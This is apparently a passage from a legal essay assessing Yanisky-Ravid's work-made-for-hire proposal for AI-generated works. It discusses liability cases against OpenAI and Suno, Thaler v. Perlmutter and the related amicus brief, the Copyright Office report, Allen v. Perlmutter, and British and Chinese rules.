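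Ayres and Balkin see AI programs as risky agents that act on people's behalf but have no intentions of their own. They argue that the law should hold the people behind these programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, and that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lighten anyone's duty. Designers, hosts and users would all have duties. For example, a user who publishes a chatbot's false accusation without checking it could be liable for defamation, and so could the designers if they built the model negligently. Yanisky-Ravid based her model partly on Balkin's earlier argument that the laws of robotics should govern the people and organisations behind the machines, but Balkin and Ayres don't single out users.

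She argues for excusing programmers largely because what their systems make is unpredictable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law and personal injury, argues against a similar excuse. Developers may say that they couldn't foresee a harm because it came about in a new or obscure way, but the article argues that accepting this would put the responsibility in the wrong place.

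German judges have had to decide whether the developer or the user of an AI system is responsible for infringement. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a particular song were, and the chatbot had produced recognisable versions of the lyrics. According to the law firm CMS, OpenAI argued that the user was responsible for any infringement.

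The court rejected that argument in November 2025, in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). OpenAI had selected the training data, trained the models and was responsible for their architecture, while the prompts had not determined any of the content. Users did not become the ones who copied merely by triggering the copying with a prompt. The judges added that the outcome could differ if a user provoked the infringing output. The case then went on appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

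In July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, although this time the people writing the prompts had supplied much more. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered each song's original lyrics, title and musical style, but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. They ran one prompt 176 times. GEMA said it then picked the outputs that showed the copying most clearly. LG München I ordered Suno to stop reproducing the resulting versions of the songs and making them available to the public.

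If a US court reasoned like this about the fox, the developer would be liable for the copy the generator made, and the furniture company for the 5,000 copies it printed. That seems fair, because each would be liable for the copying it was best able to prevent. Yanisky-Ravid's model would make the company liable for both, unless a court used the model's flexibility to hold the developer liable.

In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Goodyear (2024) opposes automatic liability for either the developer or the user. He imagines a student who asks the chatbot Claude for love song lyrics, sets them to music and posts the song online, unaware that the words resemble a Taylor Swift hit. He notes that the US Copyright Office has refused to register AI output because neither the developer nor the user has enough control over the expression.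 That same expression is the basis of the infringement claim. Like Yanisky-Ravid, Goodyear connects ownership with liability, but he uses the connection to argue against making the user automatically liable.

His argument is strongest when the system generates the lyrics and weaker once the student posts the song. Someone who prints a pirated novel also has no control over its expression, but still infringes. In a reply to Goodyear in *AI and Copyright Law*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, a professor at New York University put the "primary responsibility" on users, with technical tools as a supplement.

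Companies already separate ownership from liability by contract. Suno grants paying subscribers rights to use their songs commercially, and OpenAI's terms of use have assigned to users any rights it may have in the output. Yet in September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over the assistants' output, and to pay any resulting judgments or settlements, provided the customers had used the filters built into the product. OpenAI made a similar promise to business customers that November. Under a contract like that, the furniture company could keep whatever rights exist in the fox while the developer paid the artist. The artist could still sue the furniture company, which would then have to claim the money back from the developer.

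## How have scholars, courts and lawmakers responded?

The Trademark Reporter reprinted "Generating Rembrandt" in 2024 with its 2017 text unchanged, so the article still treated creative learning systems as partly hypothetical. The same issue carried an article on language models that hallucinate about the law and another on how much protection AI-generated images deserve.

Some writers cite the article only for background. Feliu (2023), for example, cites it in a footnote to an introductory explanation of AI systems. Feliu's law journal article is about adversarial networks, which learn by pitting one network against another.

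*Examining the Challenges of Intellectual Property in AI-Generated Productions* (Mazhar, Zare and Veysi, 2025), a survey centred on Iranian law, repeatedly cites "Yanisky-Ravid & Vardi, 2017", which is easy to mistake for "Generating Rembrandt". The survey's reference list gives the title as "Incentivizing innovation in artificial intelligence". The survey uses this source to support the view that a user who words the prompt, adjusts the settings and picks the best result is a creator, much like a director, and also for the idea of a special, more limited right in AI output. Confusing the two works would reverse Yanisky-Ravid's argument in "Generating Rembrandt", where the machine does the creating and the user is its employer.

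The survey's citations need checking. It cites the same article by Ryan Abbott both for leaving AI output in the public domain and for making AI systems legal persons, but Abbott wanted the computer's owner to hold the patent.

### The machine on the application form

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is the closest a court has come to testing Yanisky-Ravid's model. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which made a picture that he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He applied to register it with the US Copyright Office. According to Judge Patricia Millett's opinion (2025), he named the Creativity Machine as author and himself as owner, and described the work as "Created autonomously by machine".

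The Office refused because no human had created the picture. Thaler asked it twice to reconsider. Both times he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" and argued that the law shouldn't require any. In his second request, to the Office's Review Board, he also claimed the copyright through work made for hire. He pointed out that companies are not human and can already be authors under that doctrine.

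This is close to Yanisky-Ravid's proposal, with the machine as the creator and the person who runs it as the owner. But Thaler had also built and trained the machine, so the case could not show whether a user has a better claim than a programmer. He also made his claim under existing law, whereas she had asked for a new statute.

### Three answers on work made for hire

Thaler lost at every stage, and each body gave a different reason for rejecting the work-for-hire argument.

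The Review Board said that Thaler and the Creativity Machine had no contract. Congress could remove this objection more easily than any other, by exempting machines from the contract requirement.

In August 2023 Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She held that the work-for-hire provision "presuppose[s] that an interest exists to be claimed", meaning that it determines who holds a copyright but can't create one. The picture had never qualified for copyright, so Thaler had no copyright to claim even if he was the machine's employer.

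The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed her decision on March 18, 2025. Thaler had argued that "author" can't mean only human beings, because the Copyright Act treats companies and governments that hire creators as authors. Judge Millett replied that under section 201(b) the hirer is only "considered the author". She read "considered" to mean that a human being makes the work and the law immediately transfers the copyright and the status of author to the hirer.

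Later in the opinion she addressed the claim that the Creativity Machine was Thaler's employee. The Act protects only "original works of authorship", and authorship means human authorship. This also applies to works made for hire, so a human must make the work in the first instance.

The second passage is a far more serious problem for Yanisky-Ravid's model than the first. Under her model, the user only needs to be "considered" the author, as a newspaper is. But a machine must also be able to take the journalist's role, and the court held that it can't under the present Act. She had said much the same in 2017, so the ruling supports her view that existing law is insufficient. It doesn't address whether her remedy is a good one.

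### Widows, signatures and Star Trek

The Act never defines "author", so Millett inferred the meaning from the rest of the text. An author owns property as soon as the work exists. The ordinary copyright term depends on when the author dies, and the author's widow, widower or children may inherit certain rights. Authors sign transfers and have nationalities, and joint authors intend to merge their contributions. The Act treats machines as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

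She acknowledged that no single item on this list settles the question. Plenty of authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote books that qualified for copyright although the law barred them from owning the copyright. She argued that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are people. She also found support in history, since the Copyright Office had formally adopted the human authorship requirement in 1973 and Congress kept the word "author" when it rewrote the Act three years later.

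Thaler also argued that the requirement would discourage creative work. Millett answered that machines do not respond to economic incentives and that people can still seek copyright in what they make with a machine's help. Yanisky-Ravid makes the same point about incentives in Part III of her article. Millett allowed that a machine might one day respond to incentives, and mentioned Data, the android in Star Trek who writes poetry, but wrote that "there will be time enough for Congress and the Copyright Office" to deal with that.

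### What the case left open

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) explains that this leaves the D.C. Circuit's opinion in place without a Supreme Court ruling on the question.

The courts never decided whether making and using the Creativity Machine could make Thaler himself the author. He had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously, and he first argued that he was the author in the district court, where Howell held that he had waived the argument. On appeal he challenged that ruling in a single sentence, which was not enough to revive the argument. *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules*, by the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman, calls this the "crucial question" that the court left open. It is also the question that matters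 most to ordinary users, few of whom want to credit the software.

The D.C. Circuit also did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author. The Copyright Office had argued that it does, but Millett did not reach the question because the wording of the Act had already settled the case. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) also notes that the court left this open. The answer matters greatly to Yanisky-Ravid's proposal because Congress can grant copyright only to "Authors". If the Constitution uses that word to mean only humans, Congress couldn't use its copyright power to enact her model. Otherwise, nothing in *Thaler* prevents Congress from doing so. Millett said several times that adapting copyright to new technology is a job for Congress.

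### What Yanisky-Ravid told the Supreme Court

On October 31, 2025, Yanisky-Ravid, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and others filed a brief urging the Supreme Court to hear Thaler's appeal, as IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) reported. The brief cites "Generating Rembrandt" repeatedly, but the justices declined to hear the case without commenting on the article.

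Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues (2025), in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, call work made for hire a "practical answer already codified into law". In 2017 Yanisky-Ravid had thought only a new statute could make the doctrine cover machines. The change is understandable, because Thaler needed the Court to rule for him under the existing Act, and a call for legislation would not have helped him. The brief also has many signatories, so it is weaker evidence of her own opinion than the article she wrote alone. Still, it takes a different legal position from the article, and the D.C. Circuit had rejected that position seven months earlier.

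She and her co-signers also treat unpredictability differently in the brief. "Generating Rembrandt" gave the unpredictability of a machine's output as a main reason for denying that the programmer was its author. The brief says that copyright has never required predictability, citing improvised jazz and wildlife photography. If an unpredictable result can still belong to the person who started the process, the 2017 argument against programmers is much weaker. The brief even counts Thaler's programming and training of the machine in his favour.

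As an alternative, the brief relies on *Rearden v. Walt Disney* (2018), a case about motion-capture software, to argue that copyright in a program may extend to its output when the program does the "lion's share" of the creative work. That rule would normally benefit the owner of the program's copyright, usually its developer. Yanisky-Ravid argued against that result in much of Part II of her article. The conflict didn't affect Thaler's claim because he was both developer and user.

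In 2017, Yanisky-Ravid thought people would make plenty of art with AI systems even without copyright, but according to the brief, leaving such works unprotected "threatens the foundations of American creativity, innovation, and economic growth". Its evidence includes a survey in which 78 per cent of respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. But those organisations adopted AI while the Copyright Office was refusing to register purely machine-made works, so the figure hardly shows that refusing registration discourages AI use.

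Some of the brief's other claims don't stand up:

- It says that there appears to be no US case of copyright protection for a work that used AI. Millett had written that the Copyright Office does register works by human authors who use AI, and a reader of IPWatchdog replied to the report with an example, an image called "A Single Piece of American Cheese".
- It says that the lower court deferred to the Copyright Office's reading of the Act, contrary to *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Millett cited *Loper Bright* and said that her court was exercising independent judgment.
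- It notes that the Copyright Office compares prompting to commissioning an artist, and adds that under work made for hire the commissioner would own the copyright. That is usually wrong, as the dispute over James Earl Reid's statue shows.

The brief repeats the claim that a hirer accepts responsibility for infringement caused by the work. This time the footnote cites sections 101 and 201 of the Copyright Act instead of the Patent Act, but neither section makes a hirer liable for anything.

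### The Copyright Office on prompts and new laws

By the time of the brief, the U.S. Copyright Office had considered whether Congress should act. In January 2025 it published the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, after a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether AI output can be copyrighted. The vast majority of commenters thought existing law was adequate and agreed that material generated wholly by AI is not protected, but they disagreed about works with some human contribution.

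The Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the result to make the user its author, at least with the technology then generally available. That could change if tools begin to follow instructions more closely. A user can still own human-made material that remains visible in the output, a creative selection or arrangement of the output, and creative changes to it. Suppose a furniture company's designer draws a fox, has an image generator colour it in, and then repaints the background. The company could own the drawing and the repainted background, but not what the generator added.

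The Office also recommended against new legislation, finding that "the case has not been made" for more copyright protection or for a separate right for AI output. It had weighed arguments about incentives, artists with disabilities, foreign competition and legal certainty, all of which appeared again in Yanisky-Ravid's brief nine months later. The recommendation is the most direct official answer to her call for a statute, although it does not bind Congress.

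Arkansas, by contrast, has passed a law that recognises a prompter's ownership of original AI-generated output, according to Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues, who urge the federal government to do the same. But federal law governs copyright in the United States, so a state can't give a prompter the copyright that the Copyright Office refuses.

### Six hundred prompts

*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises the question that Thaler waived. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Unlike Thaler, he named himself as the author. The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind Thaler's test cases, says Allen refined the picture through more than 600 prompts. The Copyright Office still refused to register it, and Allen sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024.

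Both sides have asked Judge William Martinez to decide the case without a trial. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Allen compares Midjourney to a camera, while the U.S. Copyright Office argues that Allen wants to claim expression that Midjourney created. The Office filed its answer, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), on January 16, and Allen replied on February 27. The case was still pending on May 28, when the law firm Faegre Drinker discussed it in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

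If Allen wins, people who work hard on their prompts will own the results as ordinary human authors, without having to treat the software as their employee. Yanisky-Ravid's model would then matter mainly for people who type one line and accept the result. If he loses, the model would matter to many more users, but the loss would also confirm that only Congress can give them ownership.

### The British rule

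Since 1988, the United Kingdom has had a rule for works without a human author. Under section 9(3) of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever makes the arrangements needed to create it. The user of an image generator might well be that person, so the section can give ownership to the same person as Yanisky-Ravid's model without treating the machine as an employee.

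Yanisky-Ravid describes the British Act as protecting people "responsible for a computer's creation", which sounds like the engineers who built the computer. She then quotes section 9(3) correctly, but treats it as an example of the traditional approach that favours programmers. The section is about arrangements for creating the work, not the computer, and it doesn't say whether the programmer or the user makes them. Mazhar and colleagues give both as examples. A lawmaker who wanted users to own AI output could start from the British wording and name the user expressly. That would be much simpler than extending employment law to software.

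The British government kept the rule after a consultation in 2021 and reopened the subject in a second consultation, which ended in February 2025. The Artificial Inventor Project still described it as British law in 2026. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues list similar provisions in Ireland, New Zealand, India, South Africa and Hong Kong. Thaler has also applied to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" in India, where the application is awaiting examination.

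### Chinese rulings

Chinese courts have given rights to both companies and users, reasoning that people did the creative work. In December 2019, a district court in Shenzhen treated a stock market report produced by Tencent's Dreamwriter software as a work of the company because Tencent's staff had chosen the data, templates and style. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in *Li v. Liu* that a man held the copyright in a picture he had made with an image generator, which another person had used without permission. The court found enough intellectual and creative input in his prompting. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues report that a court in Changshu reached a similar result in March 2025.

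These rulings favour the same people and firms as Yanisky-Ravid's proposal, but they reject her premise that the machine is the creator. The outcomes differ when the user contributes little. The brief acknowledges in a footnote that another Chinese court denied copyright to a prompter who had not shown enough creative input. Under the model in "Generating Rembrandt", that prompter would have owned the pictures.
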